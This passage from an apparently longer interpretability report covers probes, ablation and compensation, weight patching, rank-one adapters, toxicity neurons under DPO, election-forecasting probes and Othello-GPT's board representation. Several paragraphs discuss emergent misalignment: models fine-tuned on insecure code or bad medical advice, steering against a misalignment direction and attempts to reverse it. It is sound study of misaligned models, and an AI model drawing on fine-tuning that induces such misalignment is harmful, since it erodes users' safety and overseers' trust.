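An edit can lower a probe's score without removing the concept, because the probe reads only one direction. Researchers can check for this by training a new probe on the edited model's activations. In the toy network from the start of the report, ablating the only neuron removes the (0, 1) probe's signal, but a new probe would still use the embedding to separate insults from neutral words perfectly along (1, 0).

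A successful new probe also doesn't show that the network still computes the concept. In *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained a small transformer to calculate the remainder when a² + b is divided by 113. A linear probe could read b² with 100% accuracy, even though the task never uses b², because the network has to represent b, and b determines b². Erasing all linearly readable information about b² still lowered the network's accuracy, because this also damaged its representation of b. That drop could easily be mistaken for evidence that the network uses b².

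Lepori and colleagues therefore searched the weights directly. Their method, circuit probing, switches off neurons within one block until the block's remaining output groups inputs by the value of the variable. It identified a circuit for a² but scored only 55% for b², where guessing would score 50%. They then applied it to GPT-2 Small and found neurons in the sixth layer's attention block that help match verbs to singular or plural subjects. Switching these off made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while switching off the same number of random neurons did not. The method failed to find such a circuit in GPT-2 Medium.

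After an edit, the most informative comparison is between new probes trained on the original model, the edited model, and a copy of the original with a random edit of equal size. If only the targeted edit makes the concept harder to read, the edited weights probably helped make it readable.

### Compensation by later layers

Ablation can understate a component's role because later components may compensate for its removal. Suppose a head adds 2 to a probe's score, and a later neuron adds 1.5 only when the head's signal is missing. Direct attribution gives the head a contribution of 2, but ablating it lowers the score by just 0.5 because the neuron adds back 1.5.

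*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found three heads in GPT-2 Small that were mainly responsible for writing the right name at the end of sentences about two people. Ablating all three reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only about 5%, because other heads compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, but it varied a lot between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

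A network can compensate for a removed head even without a backup head. In the four-layer model that Janiak and colleagues studied, later heads erase an early head's output, mainly in response to that output. Removing the early head would also remove most of the erasure, so the final residual stream would change much less than the head's direct contribution suggests.

When researchers ablate the writer, only components between it and the probe can compensate for the drop in the probe's score, so compensation is less of a problem when the probe reads soon after the writer. Researchers can also isolate the writer's direct effect by holding the later components' outputs at their original values, or ablate suspected backups together with the writer.

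Weights can also compensate if training continues. Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned responses rose from about 19% to 28%, whereas steering with matched random directions did not raise it. One possible explanation is that training changed the weights in a way that counteracted the steering.

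### Weight patching

Patching an activation can't distinguish a component that originates a signal from one that relays it, because the patched activation already includes what earlier components supplied. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead give a base model and its instruction-tuned version the same input, and copy one component's tuned weights into the base model. That component then has to produce the signal from the base model's activations.

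To measure the signal, they compute a mean difference v between prompts with and without an instruction, such as one to answer in capital letters. F is the cosine between v and the stream at a chosen layer and token. The score of component c is the share of the gap between the models that its weights restore:

(F(base with tuned c) − F(base)) / (F(tuned) − F(base))

For example, suppose tuning changes only an early neuron, which now fires on instructions. A later head reads the neuron's output and writes along v. Copying the head's activation from the tuned model into the original reproduces the signal along v, but copying the head's weights does nothing because they are the same in both models. Copying the neuron's weights does reproduce the signal, which identifies the neuron as the source.

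Sun and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.2-3B, but also tested models with 8 and 13 billion parameters. On the capital-letters task, activation patching identified heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The early neurons therefore seem more like the source of a signal that the heads relay.

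As a check, they traced backwards from the top 20 heads to the neurons that supply them. Weight patching had also selected 34% to 37% of these neurons on average, depending on the model. This is far more than expected by chance among hundreds of thousands of neurons. But the tracing formula multiplies the same weight changes by closely related gradients, so some overlap was to be expected.

Testing each neuron exactly took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion one. A gradient-based approximation took 6 seconds for the smaller model and 28 seconds for the larger one. It recovered 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model but only 49% in the larger one, so it is better suited to choosing candidates than to confirming them.

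Changes in the neurons' read directions identified the important neurons much better than changes in their value vectors did. Instruction tuning seems to have mostly changed when these neurons fire, so a search for new write directions would miss much of its effect.

Weight patching explains only the difference between two models. If two components must change together, patching either alone may restore nothing. For attention heads, the study copied only the query and output weights, because heads can share key and value weights. If tuning mainly changed what a head reads, the test would therefore understate the head's role as a source. Only six tasks gave directions strong enough to use.

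### Adapters with a known write direction

Fine-tuning can create a writer whose direction researchers know in advance. A rank-one LoRA adapter adds just one pair of vectors to a weight matrix:

(W + b aᵀ)x = Wx + (a·x) b

If W writes to the residual stream, a rank-one adapter baᵀ on W always adds a multiple of b, and the input x determines only the multiple, a·x. For example, if a = (1, 0) and b = (3, 4), the input (2, 5) gives a·x = 2, so the adapter adds 2b = (6, 8). Researchers can therefore compare b directly with a probe direction or a mean difference.

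As Masiak and colleagues explain, a weight change BA of rank two or higher has many equally valid sets of read and write directions, because BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA) for any invertible matrix M. With rank one, M is a single number, so only the scale and sign of a and b are undetermined.

A higher-rank adapter can still write nearly along one direction. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on facts about codenames, such as the distances from "City 12345" to other cities, until the model could name the real city. They placed a rank-64 adapter on the output matrix of a single MLP. The vectors the adapter added at different tokens were almost always nearly parallel.

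They then replaced the adapter with a single trained vector, which worked about as well. The trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with the mean difference, which is the average activation on the real name minus the average on the codename. Vectors from different training runs also had low cosine similarity with one another. Yet steering with the mean difference also worked in early layers. Many write directions can evidently produce the same behaviour, so a mean difference that steers well may still not be the direction the weights write.

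Results for emergent misalignment are similar. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much of each adapter's weight change lay along their misalignment direction p. For a weight change ΔW in a stream with D dimensions, their measure is

D × ‖pᵀΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared entries and a random direction scores 1 on average. A rank-32 adapter trained on insecure code scored 3.7, compared with 1.7 for one trained on secure code. But with a misalignment direction built from independent data, every score was between 1.0 and 1.5.

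Even a score of 3.7 is small in absolute terms. Qwen2.5-32B has 5,120 dimensions, so this score means that only 0.07% of the change's squared size lay along p. A rank-one adapter would get the same score if its write direction had a cosine of 0.03 with p, and a score of 1,280 if the cosine were 0.5.

The match was better for the resulting activations, which accumulate changes from many layers. With rank-one adapters throughout the model, the average shift in late-layer activations had a cosine of 0.17 with p on the same responses that defined p, but a slightly negative cosine on independent text. A mean difference may thus describe the combined effect of fine-tuning better than it describes any adapter's write direction.

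A weight component known to write a direction may have little effect by itself. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, put rank-one adapters on all seven weight matrices in each layer of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Together, the adapters recovered 73% to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning on reasoning examples across three benchmarks. But steering with individual adapter directions was inconclusive, and visible effects required more than 50 times the normal activation. Only two of the seven matrices write directly to the residual stream. The most influential adapters were on a matrix that controls when MLP neurons fire, so much of their effect probably reached the stream along value vectors that the model already had.

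Small changes in a write direction can also accompany sizeable changes in behaviour. In a Stanford student project, *Reversing Emergent Misalignment Using Simple Self-Distillation*, Banks and Huang took a misaligned model with a rank-one adapter and retrained it on its own outputs. Its misalignment rate fell by a relative 23%, while the write direction b turned by 14° (a cosine of 0.97 with the original). However, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that abrupt shifts in adapters during training did not consistently track misalignment, and that apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length.

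### Concepts that fill several dimensions

A single probe direction can miss some of the neurons that write a concept if the concept occupies several dimensions. Suppose one neuron writes an insult feature along (1, 0), another writes a threat feature along (0, 1), and harmless text sits at (0, 0). If 90% of the toxic examples are insults and 10% are threats, the mean difference between toxic and harmless text is (0.9, 0.1). Its cosine similarity is 0.99 with the insult neuron's value vector but only 0.11 with the threat neuron's.

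A search for similar value vectors would find the insult neuron and probably miss the other. Removing the mean-difference direction from a threat at (0, 1) leaves (−0.11, 0.99), so the model can still respond to the threat almost as before. An average over the whole test set would hide this failure because most of the examples are insults.

Misalignment may involve more than one direction. Drake and Eberstadt found that their independently built direction also induced misalignment, although it overlapped only modestly with the original. They describe misalignment as a partly shared subspace, which would help explain why removing one direction only halved the misaligned responses.

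To find the remaining writers, researchers can estimate separate directions for different kinds of example and combine them into a subspace. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span this subspace, the length of Uᵀv measures how much of a value vector v lies in it. Removing the subspace turns h into h − UUᵀh. In the toy example, both neurons now score 1, and the removal eliminates both insults and threats. Removing more dimensions also removes more unrelated information, so the control should remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

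## Do neurons aligned with a toxicity probe explain toxic output?

Neurons aligned with a toxicity probe explain only part of a model's toxic output. Amplifying them makes a language model more toxic, but removing hundreds of them leaves most of the toxicity in place. Changes in their activity account for only about 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity from preference training. Most of the reduction comes from small shifts in very many other neurons, which a search by cosine similarity to the probe misses.

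### The original claim

The case began with Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions. They trained a linear probe on the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens, using 90% of 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of the remaining comments correctly. Of the model's 98,304 value vectors, they then kept the 128 with the highest cosine similarity to the probe's direction.

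To interpret these value vectors, they listed the vocabulary tokens that each one promotes most. The published lists have obvious themes. A vector in layer 19 promotes swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

They also stacked the 128 vectors as the rows of a matrix and applied SVD to find the directions the vectors have in common. For example, the value vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a first singular direction of (0.95, 0.32), which lies halfway between them and accounts for 90% of their combined squared length. The perpendicular direction (−0.32, 0.95), along which the two vectors differ, accounts for the other 10%. In GPT-2 Medium, the first singular direction promoted insults and obscenities, and the next two promoted sexual words.

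Lee and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the output. They gave the model 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracted a multiple of one vector from the last layer's residual stream, and scored the continuations with an automated toxicity classifier. They chose each multiple so that perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was close to its value after preference training.

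| Change to the model | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract the probe direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| Subtract the layer-19 value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the first singular direction | 0.268 | 23.5 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Subtracting the layer-19 vector made the model complete "You are such a piece of" with "work" instead of an expletive. These directions clearly affect the output. But the method subtracts the value vector whether or not the neuron has fired, so it is a form of steering and can't show how much toxicity the neuron itself causes. The main results also lack a comparison with random vectors.

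### How preference training bypasses the aligned neurons

Lee and colleagues next asked how direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes GPT-2 less toxic. They built 24,576 pairs by having the model continue sentences from Wikipedia. In each pair, the preferred text was the model's normal continuation, and the rejected text was one they steered towards toxicity with the probe.

Training barely changed the weights. All parameters, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. But the toxic neurons became less active on the test prompts. Lee and colleagues attribute this to tiny changes in many earlier value vectors, which add up and move the residual stream out of the region where the toxic neurons fire.

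Surprisingly, most of the earlier value vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift in the stream. This happens because GPT-2's nonlinear function, GELU, gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a change in the neuron's value vector by a negative activation reverses the change, so the stream shifts the opposite way.

Suppose a toxic neuron has the read direction (1, −1) and the stream is (2, 0), so the dot product is 2 and the neuron fires. Training then changes the value vectors of 1,000 earlier neurons by (0, −0.03) each. If each of those neurons has an activation of −0.1, the changes together add 1,000 × (0, 0.003) = (0, 3) to the stream. The stream becomes (2, 3), the dot product falls to −1, and the toxic neuron nearly stops firing although its own weights are unchanged.

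On this account, DPO leaves the model's ability to write toxic text intact but avoids triggering it. Lee and colleagues observed that the toxic neurons' activations fell along with toxicity, but they didn't isolate how much of the drop in toxicity was caused by the lower activations.

### The correction

Yang and colleagues, including Lee, measured this in four models, using the same pairs of texts for DPO. Setting the 256 most aligned neurons to their average activations after DPO reproduced at most 24% of DPO's effect. It should have reproduced most of the effect if DPO worked mainly by lowering the aligned neurons' activations.

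To find the rest, they took all the neurons whose contribution to the probe's score (w·v times the activation) had fallen after DPO and divided them into four groups, according to whether w·v was positive (aligned) or negative (opposed) and whether the activation had been positive or negative before DPO. Here is an invented example of each:

| Group | w·v | Activation before | Activation after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
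|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, positive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Aligned, negative | 1 | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.1 | −0.15 |
| Opposed, positive | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Opposed, negative | −1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Each neuron lowers the score a little, and together they take it from 0 to −0.3. The last neuron's value vector points away from toxicity, but its activation is negative, so it writes towards toxicity. Training weakens this effect by bringing the activation closer to zero.

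Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two. The table's toxicity scores come from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used, so they aren't comparable with theirs.

| Model | No change | 256 aligned neurons patched | Four groups patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
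| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, Mistral's score after DPO is 0.221, which would raise the aligned neurons' share from 16.5% to 18%.)

Two signs can combine in only four ways, so the four groups together contain every neuron whose contribution fell, which is just over half of all neurons. The grouping is therefore less of a discovery than it may seem. Yang and colleagues also report that aligned neurons in these groups became less active and opposed neurons became more active. Because the value vectors hardly changed, this follows almost automatically from selecting neurons whose contribution fell.

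DPO's effect was spread widely across neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, patching only the aligned neurons with positive activations reproduced 41% of the effect, and adding the opposed neurons with negative activations raised this to 98%. In the other three models, the first group alone reproduced only 2% to 7%. The effects of different neurons don't simply add up. In Mistral, the first group, about 70,000 neurons, lowered toxicity by 0.005, while the 256 most aligned neurons lowered it by 0.052.

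The experiment holds more than half of a model's neurons at constant values, which might reduce toxicity by itself. But when Yang and colleagues patched the neurons whose contributions had risen, toxicity went up in all four models, to between 0.536 and 0.853, so constant activations alone don't explain the reduction. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) avoids constant values by running the DPO-trained model on the same text at every step and copying the chosen neurons' current activations into the earlier model before it generates the next token.

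Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without using any activations from the trained model. They selected the 55% of neurons ranked highest by cosine within the groups and changed each activation by 1%, lowering it for aligned neurons and raising it for opposed ones. This gave toxicity scores of 0.125 to 0.241, matching or beating DPO in every model, though the text overlapped somewhat less with reference continuations. Replacing the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words worked nearly as well. Their tables don't include equally small edits along a random direction, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement depends on using a toxicity direction.

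### Ability, activity and change

The dispute depends on distinguishing three sets of neurons: those that can write toxicity, those that do write it on a given prompt, and those that training changed. A neuron with an extremely toxic value vector may never fire on the prompts being studied, and a neuron that writes a lot of toxicity both before and after training doesn't explain the improvement.

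The vocabulary lists and the subtraction experiment are evidence that these neurons can affect how toxic the output is. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Projecting Out the Malice*. They trained a toxicity probe on GPT-2 Medium and another on Qwen3-0.6B. In each model, they multiplied the positive activations of the neurons most aligned with the probe by 10, and toxicity rose rapidly.

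They also silenced the 500 neurons most aligned with the probe in models that had received no detoxification training. This lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in Qwen3. In earlier experiments on GPT-2, reported in *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), suppressing more neurons sometimes made toxicity rise again. So most of the toxicity on these prompts doesn't depend on the aligned neurons, although later layers may have compensated for their removal.

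The percentages from Yang and colleagues show that most of DPO's effect comes from outside the aligned neurons, but they don't measure how much toxicity those neurons wrote in the original model. The aligned neurons still matter, since in GPT-2 Medium the 256 neurons are only 0.26% of the total but account for 24% of the effect.

Findings also differ somewhat on which neurons training changes most. Yang and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.001 to 0.004) between a neuron's cosine with the probe and the change in its activation. But Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, plotted the absolute size of the change and found a U shape. The most aligned and most opposed neurons changed the most under DPO and two other detoxification methods, while neurons with cosines near zero changed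 little.

Both results can be true. If neurons with cosines of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 change by 0.2, 0.05 and 0.2, the correlation between cosine and change is zero even though the changes are largest at the extremes. The study that found the U shape measured changes on toxic text, where strongly aligned neurons may be more active to begin with. Even if a few aligned neurons change a lot, most of the total change can still come from the many others.

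### What selection by cosine misses

The most basic problem is that a short list leaves out many small contributions. Suppose that 128 aligned neurons each add 0.02 to a toxicity score and 50,000 other neurons each add 0.0002. Each aligned neuron contributes 100 times as much as each of the others, but together the aligned neurons contribute only 2.56 of the total 12.56, or about 20%.

Selecting only the neurons with the highest cosines also ignores the sign of the activation. In GPT-2 Medium, 87% of neurons have a negative average activation on the toxic prompts, and in the other three models about half do. Yang and colleagues attribute these negative activations to smooth nonlinear functions such as GELU. The other three models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron's second read direction can also make its activation negative, and by any amount.

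A value vector strongly opposed to the probe can therefore be a source of toxicity. The vocabulary lists support this. Duan and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, examined a value vector in layer 11 of GPT-2 Medium that points away from the probe, and it promoted "damn", "darn" and "freaking" when they reversed its sign.

Third, comparing value vectors with the probe misses any neuron that triggers the aligned ones. In Lee and colleagues' own account of DPO, the decisive weight changes are in earlier layers and move the residual stream relative to the toxic neurons' read directions. Those changes need not point along the probe, so the comparison would not reveal them.

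A neuron selected for its cosine similarity to a toxicity probe may also write other information, which the cosine alone doesn't show. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits one neuron's output weights into several parts, each promoting its own set of tokens. Removing one part made its tokens 87% to 90% less frequent without disabling the neuron's other functions. Silencing a whole neuron because part of its output weights is toxic would remove those functions too.

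The selection also inherits two weaknesses of probes discussed earlier: the direction varies with the training sample, and part of it only cancels noise.

Replacing the probe with several directions did not solve these problems when Yang and colleagues tried it in GPT-2 Medium. They used the first three singular directions of 128 aligned value vectors. The directions promoted swear words, milder insults and sexual words. But 74.7% of all value vectors were aligned with at least one direction and opposed to another, and 74.3% of neurons had contributions that fell along one direction and rose along another. They concluded that they couldn't assign neurons to consistent groups and went back to a single probe.

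However, these percentages are almost exactly what chance would give. A random vector is equally likely to have a positive or negative dot product with each of three perpendicular directions, so all three signs agree only a quarter of the time. The mixed signs are not evidence that individual neurons both promote and suppress toxicity. Most neurons probably have little to do with any of the three directions, and counting signs gives them the same weight as the neurons that matter.

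Duan and colleagues removed a toxic subspace, made up of several directions, from the output weights of all the MLPs instead of choosing individual neurons. To find the subspace, they applied SVD to the differences between MLP outputs on toxic and non-toxic texts in each layer, kept the directions whose top tokens included many words from a list of offensive terms, and combined them. In tests on six models, this reduced toxicity more than DPO did. The contrast with silencing 500 neurons suggests that the direction matters more than the particular neurons that write it.

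### Party probes and other uses

Researchers have since applied the same method to other concepts. In *Reading Between the Tokens*, Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast elections from the activations of seven language models. They trained a probe for each political party in six countries, using statements and party positions from voting-advice websites. They then searched the middle and later layers for value vectors aligned with each probe.

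They set the selection cutoffs separately for each layer. They compute the cosine between the probe and every value vector in the layer, find the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, and keep a vector only if its cosine is below Q₁ − 2.5(Q₃ − Q₁) or above Q₃ + 2.5(Q₃ − Q₁). For example, if the quartiles are −0.01 and 0.01, the cutoffs are −0.06 and 0.06. The rule keeps vectors strongly opposed to the probe as well as those aligned with it.

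The rule is strict in that, if the cosines followed a Gaussian distribution, fewer than one of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B would pass by chance. But the selected vectors needn't be closely aligned with the probe, because the cutoff for random vectors in the model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would be a cosine of only about 0.06.

Ball and colleagues therefore added a check on each vector's effect. For a neuron with activation m and value vector v, they subtract 2mv from the stream x, which reverses the neuron's contribution, and compute

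log p(party token | x) − log p(party token | x − 2mv)

They keep the vector only if reversing its contribution typically makes the party's token less likely on held-out data. They call this a local necessity test, though reversing a contribution has twice the direct effect of removing it.

They also scaled up the selected vectors on 1,280 prompts that described a voter but asked about something unrelated to politics, such as ice cream. This raised the logits of party tokens, while scaling the same number of random vectors by the same amount had no significant effect. In preliminary experiments without the sign-inversion check, the interventions had no consistent effect, so alignment with the probe was not enough to identify vectors that promote a party's name.

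The random control doesn't show how much the probe adds either. Ball and colleagues selected vectors partly for their effect on party tokens but didn't apply that check to the random ones. A stricter comparison would use vectors that pass the sign-inversion check but have ordinary cosines with the probe.

The vocabulary lists for Qwen3-14B give another reason for caution. Some vectors are easy to interpret, such as one for New Zealand's Labour Party that promotes "socialist", but many are not. For both the Liberal Party of Canada and Britain's Liberal Democrats, the listed vector promotes the fragments "raries" and "RARY", which complete "libraries" and "LIBRARY". The vector may have more to do with the letters "Lib" than with liberal politics, and a check based on the party's name can't rule this out.

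The selected neurons were still useful for forecasting, so a group of neurons can evidently be useful for measurement without producing the output. Ball and colleagues described voters by traits such as age, education and political views, then averaged the neurons' activations, weighting each by the neuron's cosine similarity with the party probe. These averages were often closer to real surveys than the model's own answers were, especially for demographic traits, but the advantage varied between countries and parties.

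Aligned weights can also be a starting point for finding a mechanism. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve number puzzles and check its own answers. They found MLP weights associated with words such as "success" and "incorrect", and used them to search for the attention heads involved in checking. Disabling as few as three of those heads stopped the model from verifying its answers.

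## How does a model trained on Othello write its board state?

The first layer of a transformer trained on the board game Othello writes which squares are occupied, and researchers have traced much of this signal from the weights to the probe. The model computes the colour of each disc more gradually, using many attention heads and neurons across about five layers. Researchers have explained only a few of these neurons, and they disagree about how much single neurons do. Othello suits the problem because a short program can compute the true state of every square, so researchers know what a probe should find.

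### The game and the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so a single move can affect squares far from the new disc.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has 8 layers, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and about 25 million parameters. Each token stands for the square where a player placed a disc, and the model learns to predict the next token. The training data includes neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still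 only 0.02% when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

The model is less reliable by a stricter measure, the total probability it gives to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that this total grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58.

### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than black and white

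Li and colleagues first trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, while a probe with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. This suggested that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had performed poorly because of the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 90.9% in the earliest layer to 99.6% near the end, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75% in the same tests. About 53% of squares are occupied on average, so a probe could score about 74% by identifying every empty square and guessing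 the colour of each disc. The black-and-white probes had therefore learned almost nothing about colour.

For example, suppose one coordinate of the stream is 1 if the disc on a square is mine and −1 if it is yours, and another is 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A black disc then appears as (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white disc as (−1, 1) or (1, −1). Both colours average to (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. A nonlinear probe can multiply the two coordinates, which gives 1 for black and −1 for white.

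Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the new directions. In 1,000 positions, they added a probe direction to the stream at every layer to change the owner of one disc. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it.

The model may not rely only on the board state to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves was sometimes readable at an earlier layer than the correct board. But editing the board state late in the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

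Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked for a second linear copy of the board. They deleted the probe directions from the residual stream after layer 5 and trained new probes on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate expected from guessing among three equally common states. Taken at face value, this means that the mean differences between the states lie in the space the probes read, so filters and patterns would be much closer here than in language models. But always answering "empty" would be right for about 47% of squares, so unless the test gave the three states equal weight, the new probes did worse than that constant answer.

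The mine-and-yours result also holds for other rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on Othello and several variants, including one that removes trapped discs instead of flipping them. In a model trained on both that variant and standard Othello, the two games' probe directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.67. Yet editing the model's board state in the variant worked nearly as well with the standard Othello probes as with the variant's own.

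### Tracing empty squares to the first layer

It is easy to trace how the model records whether a square is empty. A square stays occupied once a player has filled it, so the model only has to record which moves have occurred. Nanda and colleagues multiplied each move's embedding by W_O W_V for the heads in the first layer and compared the result with the probe direction for "this square is empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 playable squares, and it is negative because the heads write the opposite of "empty". A probe that only distinguished empty squares from occupied ones scored 76.8% before the first attention block and 98.9% after it.

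*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a set of research notes from 2024, finds a separate mechanism for the latest move. For each playable square, the first MLP has one neuron that fires only when a player has just filled that square. Each of these neurons gets almost all its input from the move's embedding and contributes more than 100 times as much to its square's probe as the average neuron in the layer does.

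Attention heads bring in information about earlier moves. One head mainly carries information from the previous move, and another from the move before that. Other heads attend to all of one player's earlier moves and probably supply the rest, but the notes contain no detailed trace of them.

### Tracing colour through the layers

Colour is harder to trace because a disc can flip many times. An eight-layer transformer can't update the board 60 times in sequence, as an ordinary program would, so it has to work out the current colours from partly finished calculations at earlier moves.

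Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, proposes that attention heads copy colours from those earlier calculations. Most heads attend either to the current player's moves or to the opponent's. A head that reads from the opponent's moves must swap the labels, because a disc labelled "mine" on the opponent's turn is "yours" on the current player's. The heads give more weight to recent moves and write most strongly where a disc has just flipped, so they tend to copy the colour a disc took when it last changed.

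To test this, Maar kept only the parts of the stream that represent colour and recent flips, along with the average activation, and passed them through the heads. The resulting colours matched those written by the full attention layer on 82% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and board region. The heads' attention patterns also hardly vary between games, which removes a major obstacle to tracing from weights alone.

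Direct attribution to the board probes shows what attention and the MLPs each contribute to the board state. In one of Maar's examples, the residual stream marks square D3 as "yours" after the first layer. The next attention block changes it to "mine", apparently because D3 flipped three moves earlier. The MLP that follows marks D3 as flipped on the current move and changes it back to "yours", which is correct. Similar reversals are common in the first five layers, and most squares settle by about the sixth.

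### Reading a neuron's weights with the board probes

The cosine similarities between a neuron's input weights and the board probes show which squares it reads, and those between its output weights and the probes show which squares it writes.

For example, neuron 1393 in layer 5 (counting from 0, as the Othello studies do) has input weights that match the conditions that C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine. Letters are rows and numbers are columns, so the three squares lie on a diagonal. When all three conditions hold, C0 is a legal move because a disc there would trap the one on D1.

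The board probes account for 64% of this neuron's input weights. They span about 124 of the stream's 512 dimensions, so a random vector would have about 24% of its squared length there. The neuron therefore reads mostly board state, but the probes don't explain the other 36%. The neuron's activations suggest that the three conditions are incomplete. The diagonal is almost always present when the neuron fires strongly, but many boards with the diagonal don't activate it.

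The match is weaker on the output side. Some of the most variable neurons in layer 3 have output weights with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to a square's colour direction. This is well above the value of about 0.04 typical of random vectors, so these neurons can change the probe's reading of that square. But the colour direction accounts for only about 9% of the output weights' squared length. The rest may write to other squares or do something unrelated to the board.

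Overlap between probe directions complicates these readings. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built all 192 board directions from one vector per square and one per state, and still read the board with 99% accuracy. The vectors of neighbouring squares tended to be similar. If the probe directions overlap in the same way, a neuron that writes to one square will appear to write to its neighbours too. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself combines squares and states this way.

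A probe can also pick up a concept related to the intended one. Several neurons in layer 4 seem to write that a particular square is empty, which is odd because the model already has this information after the first layer. Their output weights match the unembedding vectors for those squares even better than they match the probe's directions, with cosines of 0.8 to 0.9, so the neurons probably promote moves to those squares. The probe came from a later layer, where a high score for a move is a good sign that the square is empty, and it had probably learned to use that score.

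### One neuron and its rule

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a companion set of notes, follows one signal from a probe back to the input. It starts early in a game, just after a player has filled A4. After layer 0, the probe finds "mine" and "yours" about equally likely for C4. After layer 1, it correctly favours "yours". The trace has four steps:

1. Along the "C4 is mine" direction, the stream entering layer 1 contributes −0.07, the attention block 0.19 and the MLP −0.77. The change therefore comes from the MLP.
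2. A few neurons supply most of the MLP's contribution, and one of the largest is neuron 421, or L1N421. Its output weights mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".
3. The stream entering the layer adds 3.62 to this neuron's input, while the layer's own attention block adds −0.08. The 3.62 consists of 1.00 from the embedding, 1.50 from the first attention block and 1.12 from the first MLP.
4. Most of the MLP's 1.12 comes from the neuron that detects a move on A4.

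L1N421 responds to a disc on A4 by marking the squares below it as "yours". This makes sense because any discs the move flips now belong to the player who just moved, the opponent of the player about to move.

The notes then check what the neuron does when a player fills A4 in 50 games.

| State of B4 and C4 after the move | Games | What L1N421 does |
|---|---|---|
| Both are yours | 37 | Fires, correctly |
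| At least one is empty | 6 | Stays silent |
| Both are occupied, but at least one is mine | 7 | Fires, wrongly |

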